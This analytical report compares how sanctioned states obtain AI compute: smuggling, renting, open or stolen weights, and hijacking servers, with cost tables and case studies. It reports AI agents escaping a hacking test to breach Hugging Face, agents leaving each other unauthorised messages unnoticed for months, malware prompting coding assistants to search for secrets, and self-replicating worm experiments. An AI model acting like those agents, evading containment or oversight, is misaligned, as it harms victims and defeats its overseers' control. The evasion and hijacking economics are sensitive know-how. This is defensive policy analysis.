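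Iranian officials presented a national AI platform in March 2025. Nearly 100 researchers and other experts worked on it, and Sharif University of Technology in Tehran was a key partner. The platform runs on GPUs and should keep working when Iran is cut off from the global internet. An official said it does not use any foreign model service. Officials described the platform as open-source, which suggests it may build on downloaded models, though they did not name any.

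The government also promised a national GPU farm. In Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, Vice-President Hossein Afshin said that Iran had already procured the equipment and that all the GPUs would be running by late September 2025. He warned of a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances" and did not say how many GPUs there were or where the farm would be. The National's survey of Iran's AI programme that December did not mention the farm, which is only weak evidence that the opening slipped.

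On 5 April 2026, during the US-Israeli offensive against Iran, a strike hit Sharif University's data centre. The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that the building supported the national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. The article does not say how many GPUs the strike destroyed or whether any belonged to the promised farm, which may have been elsewhere or unfinished.

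A state that owns its chips can't lose them through a closed account, as a renter could, but an enemy could bomb the building that houses them. If a strike cut a cluster's life from three years to one, the cost of each delivered GPU-hour would rise from about $5.70 to $16.60 at Iranian prices. The state could spread its servers among ordinary offices, which would protect its ability to run models but make large training runs impractical. Chips rented in a neutral country would be much safer from such an attack.

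Soliman considers electricity another deep weakness, because Iran lacks a modern grid, steady power and the cooling that large data centres need. The war made this worse. According to a later Iran International headline, Iran was entering the winter with a third of its gas capacity lost, and gas fuels most of its power stations. Generators could provide the 1.4 megawatts or so that the 1,100 H100s would need, but a national network of large data centres would be much harder to power.

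Iran has capable researchers. The National cites a ranking that places the country 15th in the world for AI publications, but also reports that young specialists are leaving because there is little demand for their work. One explanation, from *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026), is that Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, but members of the elite seized successful companies and many founders gave up. A country with few large private technology firms also has fewer buyers whose orders look lawful but could hide a state purchase.

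### Russia's 8,000 H100s

Russia's government wants AI for its weapons, its public services and its control of information. In November 2025, Putin called critical dependence on foreign systems unacceptable and announced a central headquarters to direct the industry, according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Russia still relies on foreign chips, and has bought more of them than either Iran or North Korea is known to have bought.

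The largest known purchase went through Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company. It exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August 2024, according to TechSpot's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Records for 998 of the servers listed H100s, which makes 7,984 chips at eight per server. The other 113 may have held H100s or a comparable AMD chip.

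The servers had come to India from Malaysia, which shipped 1,407 of the same model there between March and August. Shreya then sold its 1,111 to two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S. LLC. India does not take part in the American and European sanctions, and the exports were legal under Indian law. A state that finds a willing seller in such a country needs deception only earlier in the supply chain, when the manufacturer or its distributor asks who the customer is.

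TechSpot's average price of $260,000 a server works out to about $32,500 per GPU. That is within the range that smugglers serving China originally paid their suppliers, and far below Iran's reported premium. The final users may have paid more, since the trading companies would have wanted a profit.

If the 7,984 H100s were in one place with suitable links, they could complete the main stage of V4-Pro's training in about five weeks, drawing roughly 10 megawatts. Job C, at the scale of Grok 4, would take them five years. The purchase is very large for a sanctioned state but modest by the standards of Chinese companies. INF Tech, a single startup, had racks in Jakarta with about two-thirds as much computing power.

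### Why the trade figures seem to disagree

A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, used UN trade data to calculate that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84 percent from before the war. That appears inconsistent with the Indian shipments, since Russia bought 8,000 H100s in the same period.

The dates do not explain it. The article appears to be from December 2025, so its figure for "last year" would be for 2024. The Indian shipments also took place in 2024.

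The two investigations probably differ because they counted different goods. Customs officers normally classify a complete server as a computer, separately from loose chips and graphics cards. The Journal refers to chips, but its article does not list the trade codes it used.

The Journal's other figures support this explanation. It found that 92 percent of the imports came from China and Hong Kong, which leaves at most 8 percent for India. If the percentages measure value and the imports included the $300 million of Indian servers, the total would have been at least $3.75 billion. An 84 percent fall would then mean that Russia had imported at least $23 billion of AI chips a year before the war. That is not credible, because its imports of all goods were then worth roughly $300 billion a year. The Journal's count therefore almost certainly excluded the Indian servers.

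Both findings can therefore be right. Russia lost most of its trade in separate chips but still obtained a large batch inside finished servers. The 84 percent figure does not measure any change in Russia's total AI computing power, and Shreya's five months of shipments may not have continued at the same rate after August 2024.

### Russia's other supplies

Russia still has many suppliers of ordinary servers. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk* traces parts through Hong Kong shell companies and firms in Serbia and Slovakia, and cites a count of 35,000 servers delivered to Russia in 2024. Government bodies and state-owned companies account for almost half of the market. Most of the servers are not AI servers, since Russia also needs them to store internet traffic, filter websites and run surveillance cameras. Even Russian-branded servers use Intel and AMD processors.

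Some Russian manufacturers openly design machines around forbidden chips. Sokolov reports that Delta Computers introduced its Sprut XL in December 2025, with room for up to 20 Nvidia H200s. A full machine would have about 2,800 GB of GPU memory, enough to run GLM-5.2 at full precision. The datasheet shows that the machine can take H200s, but not that Delta has sold any with them. Still, Delta probably wouldn't have designed the machine unless it expected to get the chips, and its founder acknowledges that the company depends on foreign chips.

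The Russian military has little trouble getting smaller AI hardware. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service said it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Russian S-71 cruise missile. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* notes that a German shop sells such modules for €685 and that the AI chip controls do not cover them. The module could help a missile recognise its target but could not train a large language model.

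Russians also get access to AI models without buying chips. According to To Vima, they pay for ChatGPT through intermediaries or with bank cards from Kazakhstan, Armenia or the United Arab Emirates, and some leading Russian models are based on Chinese open-source ones. According to Sokolov, the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin in December 2025 that officials who use Western models for their daily work will leak state secrets. If he is right that officials use these models, parts of the Russian government have found foreign hosted models more useful than domestic ones.

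China is now Russia's main partner, though in 2021 China and Hong Kong together accounted for only 22 percent of the imports in the Journal's analysis. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sberbank, the state-owned bank that leads Russia's AI work, to develop AI with China. Huawei's AI chips, which can run Z.ai's models, would be an obvious way for Sberbank to reduce its dependence on smuggled Nvidia hardware, but it would have to compete with Chinese customers for them. Quality is another risk. According to 2022 reports cited by TechSpot, 40 percent of the chips Russia bought on the Chinese grey market were defective. At that rate, Russia would spend two-thirds more for each working chip than if none were defective.

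### What holds each state back

North Korea's main constraint appears to be access to advanced chips. It could pay for and power dozens of H100 servers, but the newest GPU in its published research dates from 2018. Its aims may partly explain the old hardware. INSS finds that North Korean scientists concentrate on small, efficient models, and sees this as a way of coping with scarce hardware. But cameras and drones also need small models, so the scientists might choose them even if they had better chips. Kimsuky's work on stolen documents gives the country a stronger reason to want an H100 server.

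Iran is short of money as well as access. At triple prices, a budget of $115 million buys only a third of what it otherwise would, and Iran cannot count on keeping a large cluster powered or intact. These problems make a national training centre a poor investment while the threat of air strikes lasts, but an Iranian agency could still buy one or two servers and run an open-weight model in an ordinary building.

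Russia has shown it can spend $300 million on servers in five months, and 10 megawatts is a small load for a country with its energy resources. It has more trouble steadily buying large numbers of chips. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told the Journal that Russia does not have nearly enough GPUs even for its current needs.

Russia also lacks skilled workers. Russian officials say that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not come back. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in the industry, estimates that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented AI workers have gone. She left too, so her figure may be high, but Kiselev also says that Russia's most successful technology businesses now operate abroad. His examples include Nebius, a Dutch company set up by the founder of Yandex, which supplies AI computing power to Microsoft.

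The shortage of skilled people may help explain why the 8,000 H100s have produced no obvious result. They had far more computing power than DeepSeek-V3's training required, yet in late 2025 the best Russian model ranked only 25th on a Russian-language comparison site. The servers may instead have gone to many different users, or to military work that nobody publishes. According to TechSpot, Bloomberg traced them only as far as the two trading companies.

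## Comparing the routes on cost, scale, detection and reliability

At late-2026 prices, a front company would pay about $6 an hour to rent an H100. Smuggled chips cost about $3 to $9 for the same amount of work. A hijacked chip can cost anywhere from less than $1 to more than $50 an hour, depending mostly on how long the intruders keep it.

In the table, "measured" marks a count or a published price, and "estimated" marks anything that depends on an assumption. For the two model routes, scale again means the strength of the model.

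| Route | Cost | Scale | Detection | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | $2.80–$8.80 per GPU-hour (estimated) | 8,000 H100s to Russia in five months (measured) | 10–80% of chips sent to China (estimated); share of orders stopped (unknown) | 80% useful time after delivery (estimated) |
| Rented chips | $6 per GPU-hour (estimated) | 2,300 Blackwell chips for one Chinese company (measured); sanctioned states (unknown) | Unknown | How long accounts last (unknown) |
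| Open weights | Almost nothing (measured) | Six to seven months behind closed models on cyber work (estimated) | Almost zero (estimated) | Existing copies permanent; future releases (unknown) |
| Stolen or copied closed model | Up to $10 million for a major theft (estimated) | Equal to the closed model if stolen, weaker if distilled (estimated) | Unknown | Copy permanent; lead of about six months at most (estimated) |
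| Hijacked compute | $0.80–$53 per GPU-hour (estimated) | About 100 A100s in the most valuable known cluster (estimated) | Unknown | Held for 22 hours to two months in two known cases (measured) |

Several of the measured entries describe Chinese companies or criminals, so they show what a route can supply rather than what a sanctioned state has obtained from it.

### Pricing the three jobs

Job A is running an open model for a year, which takes 70,000 GPU-hours. Job B is fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes 300 GPU-hours. Job C is training at the scale of Grok 4, which takes 350 million GPU-hours.

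Smuggled chips became much more expensive during 2026. In April, a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, put the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300s, the successor to the B200, at about 7 million yuan ($1 million), compared with $550,000 in the United States. Quotes in Shenzhen passed 15 million yuan in September and 17 million by 10 October, according to Caijing's *倒卖B300* (2026). By December the price was about 22 million yuan ($3 million), according to three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post, cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

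Estimates of the premium differ because they use different US prices. Freedom Bunker puts the Chinese price at 2.5 to 4 times US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* puts it at 5 to 6 times a US price of $500,000 to $600,000. The two sources roughly agree on the Chinese price itself, so it is the safer starting point.

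A B300 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a $3 million server costs about $165,000 per H100-equivalent. With the earlier assumptions (three years in service, 10 percent spares, 13 cents an hour for electricity and 80 percent useful time), each delivered hour costs

($165,000 × 1.1 / 26,280 + $0.13) / 0.8 ≈ $8.80.

The same calculation gives $2.80 for an H100 at its 2024 grey-market price of $50,000. One Shenzhen reseller had run out of B300s and offered only H200s, H100s and A100s, but Freedom Bunker gives no prices for those.

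Rental prices have also risen, so the $3 an hour used earlier is out of date. IntuitionLabs found H100s listed on 10 October at $3.99 an hour from two specialist providers, Runpod and Lambda. Lambda had charged $2.99 in 2025. Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time and $6.88 on demand. At $4 an hour, a 50 percent markup for the intermediary brings the price to $6, and setting up the front company adds $50,000. This estimate assumes every rented hour is useful, which makes renting look slightly cheaper than it is.

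There is no published figure for what a break-in costs the intruders. They have to find a machine with suitable GPUs, get in, install their software, and start again when the owner removes them. RAND's budget for a lone professional hacker, up to $10,000 for several weeks, comes to about $500 per working day if "several" means four. Suppose each break-in takes ten working days, or $5,000, and reaches one server with eight H100s. If the intruders hold it for 72 hours, use 60 percent of its capacity and lose a tenth of the work to restarts, they get

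8 × 72 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 311 GPU-hours,

at about $16 each. If they hold it for two months, they get about 6,200 GPU-hours at $0.80 each.

| Job | Smuggled | Rented | Hijacked, 72 hours per break-in | Hijacked, two months per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $196,000–$616,000 | $470,000 | $1.1 million (225 break-ins) | $60,000 (12 break-ins) |
| B | $840–$2,640 | $1,800 with an existing front, $51,800 with a new one | $5,000 (one break-in) | $5,000 (one break-in) |
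| C | $1 billion–$3.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $5.6 billion (1.1 million break-ins) | $280 million (56,000 break-ins) |

In the table, job A takes more than the roughly 120 break-ins that would keep one server running all year, because the intruders get only 54 percent of each server's capacity. The figure for job B is based on the assumption that one break-in reaches two linked servers.

The costs in the smuggling column cover only the part of the chips' life that each job uses, but the state has to buy whole servers. For job A, it would pay $400,000 for eight H100s at the 2024 price or $3 million for a B300 server. For job B, it would pay $800,000 or $3 million for less than a day's work. The chips for job C would cost $2 billion to $6.6 billion.

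These figures largely suggest that hijacking saves little money on small jobs, because renting is cheap, and cannot give the largest jobs enough uninterrupted computing time. It should therefore be the best choice only when a state lacks access to chips rather than money.

For job A, hijacking could save at most the $470,000 rental bill, even if the hackers worked for free. That is about 0.4 percent of Iran's announced AI funding, the smallest known budget among the three states. For job B, a state that already has a front company would spend less by renting than by hijacking.

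The low price for job C means very little. At 54 percent of capacity, the hackers would need about 74,000 H100s at any one time. If they hijacked clusters of 1,000 and held each for 72 hours, they would have to break into about 25 new clusters every day for a year. Even then, the chips would be spread across dozens of networks and could not work together as the job requires.

### When the pattern fails

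The cost of hijacking depends almost entirely on how much a break-in costs and how long it lasts, and nobody knows either figure well. The table shows the cost per delivered GPU-hour on an eight-GPU server.

| Time held | $500 per break-in | $5,000 per break-in | $50,000 per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 hours | $5.30 | $53 | $530 |
| 72 hours | $1.60 | $16 | $160 |
| Two months | $0.08 | $0.80 | $8 |

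At $5,000 per break-in, hijacking becomes cheaper than renting at $6 an hour once the intruders hold a server for about eight days. In September, specialist providers charged as little as $1.99 an hour and the largest clouds as much as $14.24, according to IntuitionLabs. With the same 50 percent markup on those prices, the intruders would break even after 16 days at the lowest price and a little over two days at the highest.

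The clearest exception to this pattern is a very large job that splits into independent pieces. Suppose a state wants to run an open-weight model on the equivalent of 100 H100 servers for a year, or about 7 million GPU-hours. Renting would cost $42 million. If its hackers could hold each hijacked server for two months, they could do the same work with about 1,130 break-ins, at a cost of $5.6 million. They would need to hold about 185 servers at any one time and replace three a day. An agency might need this much capacity to run thousands of automated hacking agents, but would never need it to draft phishing messages.

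Automation could also weaken the pattern. ShadowRay's attackers already used scripts to find and take over machines. If automation cut the cost of a break-in to $500, hijacking would become cheaper than renting at $6 after 19 hours. The $5,000 estimate may therefore be too high for poorly protected servers, though it may be too low for well-defended ones with eight idle H100s.

Price changes have also affected whether smuggling is cheaper than renting. At the old prices, smuggling was cheaper for a state that would use its chips more than 43 percent of the time. Now, if a B300 server is used for three years, smuggling it is cheaper than renting at $6 an hour only if the server costs less than about $2 million, and the Chinese price rose above that around September. If the chips lasted five years, smuggling would still be slightly cheaper, at about $5.35 per delivered hour.

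Those Chinese figures are asking prices, and many of the servers on offer may not exist. Caijing describes a middleman who spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. He followed a tip to a Shenzhen hotel and found 40 or 50 other middlemen outside. If a third of prepaid orders never arrived, the cost per delivered hour would rise from $8.80 to about $13.

Prices outside China, by contrast, have been falling. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers offered thousands of B300s after the November rule, many meant for data centres that served Chinese customers. Rents on multi-year contracts for some advanced chips reportedly fell 30 to 40 percent within weeks, though Freedom Bunker notes that the drop seems concentrated in South-East Asia and that general rental indices have fallen less.

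A front company in a third country might therefore avoid most of the Chinese premium, as Russian buyers did in 2024 by importing through India. The premium in China was also much smaller in the summer of 2025, at about 50 percent for a B200 server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. A 50 percent premium on a $550,000 B300 server would bring the cost to about $2.50 per delivered hour, less than half the price of renting. Smuggling is therefore the cheapest route for a state that can buy where chips are legal and will use them heavily for years, but renting is cheaper for a state that can buy only in Shenzhen.

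### What stolen cryptocurrency buys

North Korea could pay for rented GPUs with stolen coins, but it loses part of their value on the way. The number of GPU-hours it gets is

hours = (S × k − F) / r,

where S is the value of the stolen coins, k is the fraction left after laundering, F is the cost of the front company and r is the hourly rent.

Published estimates of k range widely. RUSI's *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds* (2022) cites a CNAS estimate that in some transactions North Korea loses two-thirds of what it stole. A researcher quoted in CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion* suggests a loss of 15 percent to freezes, fees and brokers, and calls that optimistic. The usual loss probably lies between these figures, since the first describes the worst deals of several years ago and the second is a hopeful guess about a more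 recent theft.

The table assumes a budget of $10 million in unfrozen cryptocurrency, a rental price of $6, and a cost of $50,000 for a front company. The last three columns show what hijackers would need to get the same number of compute hours within a year.

| Left after laundering | Rented GPU-hours | GPUs hijacked at any one time | Break-ins at 72 hours each | Break-ins at two months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
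| One-third | 547,000 | 116 | 1,760 | 88 |
| Half | 825,000 | 174 | 2,650 | 133 |
| 85 percent | 1.41 million | 298 | 4,530 | 226 |

Even in the worst case, $10 million would pay for almost eight years of job A. The rented hours, spread over a year, would require 62 to 161 GPUs, far below the November rule's threshold.

The $10 million is about 0.4 percent of the coins that the Binance thieves still held at the end of October. It is also small compared with an ordinary North Korean theft. TRM Labs counts 100 incidents since 2017, totaling $12.8 billion, and attributes $9.1 billion of that to five of them. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each. If a third of that survived laundering, one such theft would pay for more than 2 million GPU-hours.

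For North Korea, then, hijacking mainly uses up the time of hackers who could be stealing cryptocurrency instead. A team that can get into well-run corporate networks would usually get more compute by robbing an exchange and renting GPUs than by breaking into GPU servers. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the average excludes failed attempts and is still raised by a few larger thefts. Robbing an exchange also requires different skills from taking over a neglected server, and less capable hackers might manage only the server.

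Using stolen coins to rent compute may be harder than stealing them. According to 38 North's *A Focus On "Cashing Out"* (2026), Chinese and South-East Asian brokers buy North Korea's coins at a discount, then pay its front companies or suppliers in ordinary money. North Korean agencies have also tried to pay suppliers directly in stablecoins, including for Russian fuel in 2024. If a data centre accepted stablecoins, North Korea could avoid selling to brokers at a discount, though the issuer could still freeze the coins.

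### Why detection rates do not compare

Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of the chips smuggled to China are discovered. Comparing that share with a hijacker's chance of being noticed doesn't show which route is safer.

Epoch AI's rate is the share of smuggled chips that investigators find, which can differ greatly from the share of smuggling schemes they find. Suppose one group smuggles 9,000 chips and nine others smuggle 100 each. If investigators catch only the largest group, they find 91 percent of the chips but 10 percent of the schemes. A state that wants only two servers would need the share of schemes to judge its risk, and nobody has estimated that.

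The number of reported cases is also a poor guide to how often states use each route, because the evidence comes from different sources. Prosecutors and journalists expose smuggling, and they focus mostly on large cases. Researchers find hijackers partly through decoy servers, which record attacks that gained the attackers nothing. A victim's cloud bill is better evidence that a hijacking succeeded, but the victim may never publish it. Stealing weights leaves the original file in place and adds nothing to a bill, so the theft might leave no sign.

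An analyst should also distinguish between someone noticing the act, someone linking it to a government, and the state losing the capability. These events can happen in any combination.

Freedom Bunker reports that Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace a rack of Nvidia GB300 chips to a Shanghai data centre, after a local company had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. The journalists also identified the owner, which still had the chips.

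In one Russian case, by contrast, the military link is clearer than the evidence of smuggling. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that the research company WireScreen found a Chinese reseller, Runli, offering Russian buyers 80 B300 servers in October 2026. Trade records show that Runli had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies, and one of its customers says it supplies Russian state defence orders. But the records do not list the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips.

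Jason Cheng, a dealer in Shenzhen, told the Washington Post that his customers include Russians and Iranians, according to Tom's Hardware. Stan reports a similar claim, apparently from the same interview, so the two articles should count as one source. Cheng's statement makes it more likely that Nvidia chips reach both countries through China, but it does not show whether his customers work for their governments or which chips they bought.

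Hijackers usually lose access once the owner discovers the intrusion, whether or not anyone learns who they were. Even if almost every hijack is eventually discovered, a short job can finish first. If the owner is equally likely to notice at any hour and intruders keep access for 72 hours on average, they have about a three-in-five chance of finishing a 35-hour job such as job B undisturbed.

A state that rents chips can lose access to them even if nobody identifies it, because under the November rule a cautious operator may drop a customer whose ownership is unclear. If the state steals weights instead, it keeps its copy even when investigators detect the theft and attribute it.

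### Combining the routes

Of the ways to get both a model and the chips to run it, using open weights on smuggled servers is the most durable, because no supplier can take back the weights or the servers. But B300 orders in China now take several weeks or longer, and a state could start running open weights on rented servers much sooner.

Running stolen weights takes more careful planning. By the earlier estimate, a closed model with 1.8 trillion parameters compressed to 4 bits each needs two H100 servers. Renting them for three months would cost about $260,000, including the front company, while the theft might cost $10 million. A single B300 server has more than enough memory, and buying one would keep the weights off somebody else's disks. It would cost $3 million, less than a third of the cost of the theft. The state should have the server before it steals the model, because a six-week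 wait would use up half of a three-month lead.

A state could also rent chips that somebody else has smuggled into China. In April, The Standard reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract, or about $4.65 per GPU-hour. Renting this way would avoid both the purchase price and a Western provider's customer checks. But by December, one Shenzhen reseller had no B300s to rent. The Chinese owner would also be able to see as much of the state's activity as any other compute provider could.

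Hijacked machines could also generate answers for reinforcement learning while a small state-owned cluster updates the weights. With the four-to-one split in Prime Intellect's run, a 100,000-GPU-hour job would need 20,000 hours on the state's own chips and 80,000 elsewhere. Renting those 80,000 hours would cost $480,000, while hijacking them would cost about $64,000 if each break-in lasted two months. Losing a machine would waste only its unfinished answers. But every hijacked machine would need a copy of the model, so an owner who discovered the break-in could copy it.

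## When hijacked compute would be the preferred route

Hijacking saves a state money but uses its hackers' time, so it makes sense as a first choice only when the state has a problem that money cannot easily solve. That could be the case if nobody will rent or sell it GPUs, a job is too short to justify setting up a front company, or a payment trail would be dangerous. It could also be the case if the data is already on the victim's network, or if the hackers are breaking in for another reason and the compute is a by-product.

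### If nobody will rent or sell

None of the three states is completely cut off from buying chips. Russian companies bought about 8,000 H100s in 2024, Iranian buyers find older chips at triple the price, and North Korea can pay brokers with stolen cryptocurrency. There appears to be no public case of a state hijacking GPUs because every supplier had refused to sell to it.

Renting can also fail many times before hijacking becomes cheaper. For job A, running an open model for a year, the GPU time costs $420,000 at $6 an hour, and each front company costs another $50,000. Hijacking the same work costs about $1.1 million if each break-in lasts 72 hours. The state could therefore set up about fourteen fronts, and lose all but one, before renting cost as much as hijacking. A state in a hurry might give up on renting sooner, because each failure also delays the work by weeks or months.

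### Short jobs

For job B, which takes 300 GPU-hours, a state with no front company would pay $51,800 to rent compute and about $5,000 to hijack it. This is the clearest case where hijacking is cheaper, but the advantage disappears once the state has a front company it can reuse.

The best real examples of short jobs involve other people's model servers. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes outsiders who connected their own AI agents to decoy servers. In March 2026 one of them used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with a decoy that researchers had deliberately left accessible with a default key. The labels that identify a program are easy to fake, so Zenity Labs compared the requests with ones it generated itself. Another visitor seemed to be preparing an attack tool but had not yet given it a target. In this arrangement the agent runs on the intruder's computer and only the model runs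 on the victim's, so an intruder who loses one server can switch to another and repeat the last request.

Criminals sell access to hijacked AI servers. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports 35,000 attack sessions against the company's decoys and describes a group that finds exposed AI servers, checks that they work and resells access to them. SecurityWeek, reporting the same findings, calls the group's members cybercriminals. Neither account mentions a government, though a state's agents could be among the customers.

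### Work that must not lead back to the state

A hijacker leaves no invoice, payment or front company for investigators to trace, but does leave evidence on the victim's machines. Investigators may learn little from it at first. For example, Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, and when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the attack.

OpenAI itself traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own AI agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents, which had escaped from a test of hacking ability. OpenAI linked them to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July, whereas a government would have kept quiet.

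However, Hugging Face had only a few days to investigate, and attribution can come later, as it did for the Iranian hackers who mined cryptocurrency on a US agency's network. A state that already owns a server is better off using it, because nobody outside can see what it does there. Secrecy is therefore a reason to hijack compute only for a state that has no suitable chips of its own and worries more about being traced through payments than through a victim's logs. No state is known to have hijacked GPUs for that reason.

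### Data already on the victim's network

In August 2025 an attacker took over the publishing account for Nx, a programming tool with about 4 million downloads a week, and released versions containing malware. The malware used AI tools on victims' own computers to search for secrets. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says the infected versions stayed available for just over five hours. In his timeline, the public code registry removed them after a little over four hours, and the longer figure seems to run until Nx's owner cut off the compromised account.

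The malware looked for AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon that programmers had installed, and prompted them to list files that might be valuable. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* estimates that about half of the victims had such an assistant. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default restrictions stopped almost a quarter of those to Gemini. The assistants often searched only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files.

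The AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. It produced about 20,000 files containing fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000, so ordinary code exposed most of them. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* also found that the AI step often failed, partly because a model can respond differently to the same request.

The Nx case is weaker evidence for hijacked compute than it first appears, because the assistants' models ran on their developers' servers. The attacker stole model access and took over no GPUs. Wiz does not link the attacker to a government. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* also discusses LAMEHUG, the nearest state-linked case, which relied on a hosted model too.

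A large collection of documents also doesn't have to be read where it is stored. At four bytes per token, a million documents of 16,000 tokens each take up about 64 GB as plain text. Copying them out over a 100-megabit connection takes about an hour and a half, while reading them on the server benchmarked for job A takes about 19 days. A spy would run less risk by copying the text and reading it elsewhere. Working on the victim's network makes more sense for video and recordings, which are far larger, or where the owner watches outgoing traffic closely.

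### Compute as a by-product

The best demonstration that an intrusion can supply its own computing is a laboratory experiment. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and used an open-weight model to select its attacks. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. That copy then directed the worm on machines that could not run a model themselves.

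Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. On average it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. They describe 23.1 machines as 73.8 percent of the network, but it is 70 percent. They seem to have divided by 31.3, the number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified, instead of by 33.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on deliberately vulnerable test machines. A model had to break in, install a copy of an open-weight model and start it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4, from the previous generation. An open model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single A100, succeeded in 33 percent.

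Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the compute. But the worm used that compute to keep spreading, and the experiment did not measure how much would be left for a state's other work. The worm also had no means of hiding, so the tests cannot show how long it would survive on a network with alert defenders. A model that fits on one GPU is also much weaker than GLM-5.2, which needs a full server.

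The main drawback of by-product compute for a state is the risk to the original operation. Suppose its spies have access to a network that would cost $1 million to regain. An eight-GPU server there would deliver about 6,200 GPU-hours over two months, worth $37,000 at the rental price. Using it would be worthwhile only if the extra load raised the chance of discovery by less than 3.7 percentage points. Hackers with a less valuable foothold can accept more risk. The Iranian group's mining is one state-linked example of hackers using a victim's processors in this way.

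### Does AI make hijacking cheap?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction. On 10 July they found login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day they used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters. A state that could do this at will would need far fewer skilled people for each break-in.

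Controlled tests also show AI models getting better at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten and had completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend.

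AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests also began after the attacker already had access. They are good evidence that AI can move through a poorly protected network, but provide little evidence about whether it can stay in one.

An attack run by AI also needs its own computing power. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes OpenAI saying its models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute". AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On the server benchmarked for job A, that would take about 3 hours if the model only read text and 21 hours if it only wrote text.

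If an open model needed that budget and succeeded once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did in July, each success would take between 28 and 210 server-hours. A hijacked server held for 72 hours provides the equivalent of only 39 hours of full use. An open model that attacked a whole network to get one GPU server could therefore use more compute than it gained. Taking over a neglected server should need far fewer tokens, so a hijacker who picks easy targets would use less compute for each server gained.

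Cheaper break-ins also don't help intruders keep a machine longer. If AI cut the cost of a 72-hour break-in from $5,000 to $500, the cost of hijacked compute would fall from $16 to $1.60 per GPU-hour. If owners then used AI to evict intruders after eight hours, it would rise to $14.50.

Some defenders already work this way. Hugging Face first spotted the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. It disclosed the break-in five days after the agents first ran commands on its servers, and had removed the agents by then. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several.

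Many owners are slow to notice or respond to intrusions. More than a day after GitHub removed the data stolen in the Nx attack, almost 90 percent of the exposed GitHub keys still worked. Wiz contacted over 50 affected organisations, and most had not known about the theft. Even a leading AI company can miss unusual activity among its own AI jobs. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May, and staff did not grasp the full extent until July. An outside intruder would have had a harder time, because those agents were running on computers OpenAI had given them. Still, the delay suggests a hijacker's AI job could pass for the owner's work for weeks.

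AI-assisted hacking does not give scattered machines fast links either. Slow links mainly raise the cost of training rather than prevent it. Rahman estimates that training over 100-megabit connections costs about three times as much as training in one place, but this assumes a developer who buys the hardware and keeps it for up to two years. In the same model, four servers with a total of 32 H100s, costing $1.6 million, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, about a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. A state that can smuggle in four servers is better placed to train a model than one that has to keep finding new machines to hijack.

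### Would tighter controls push states toward hijacking?

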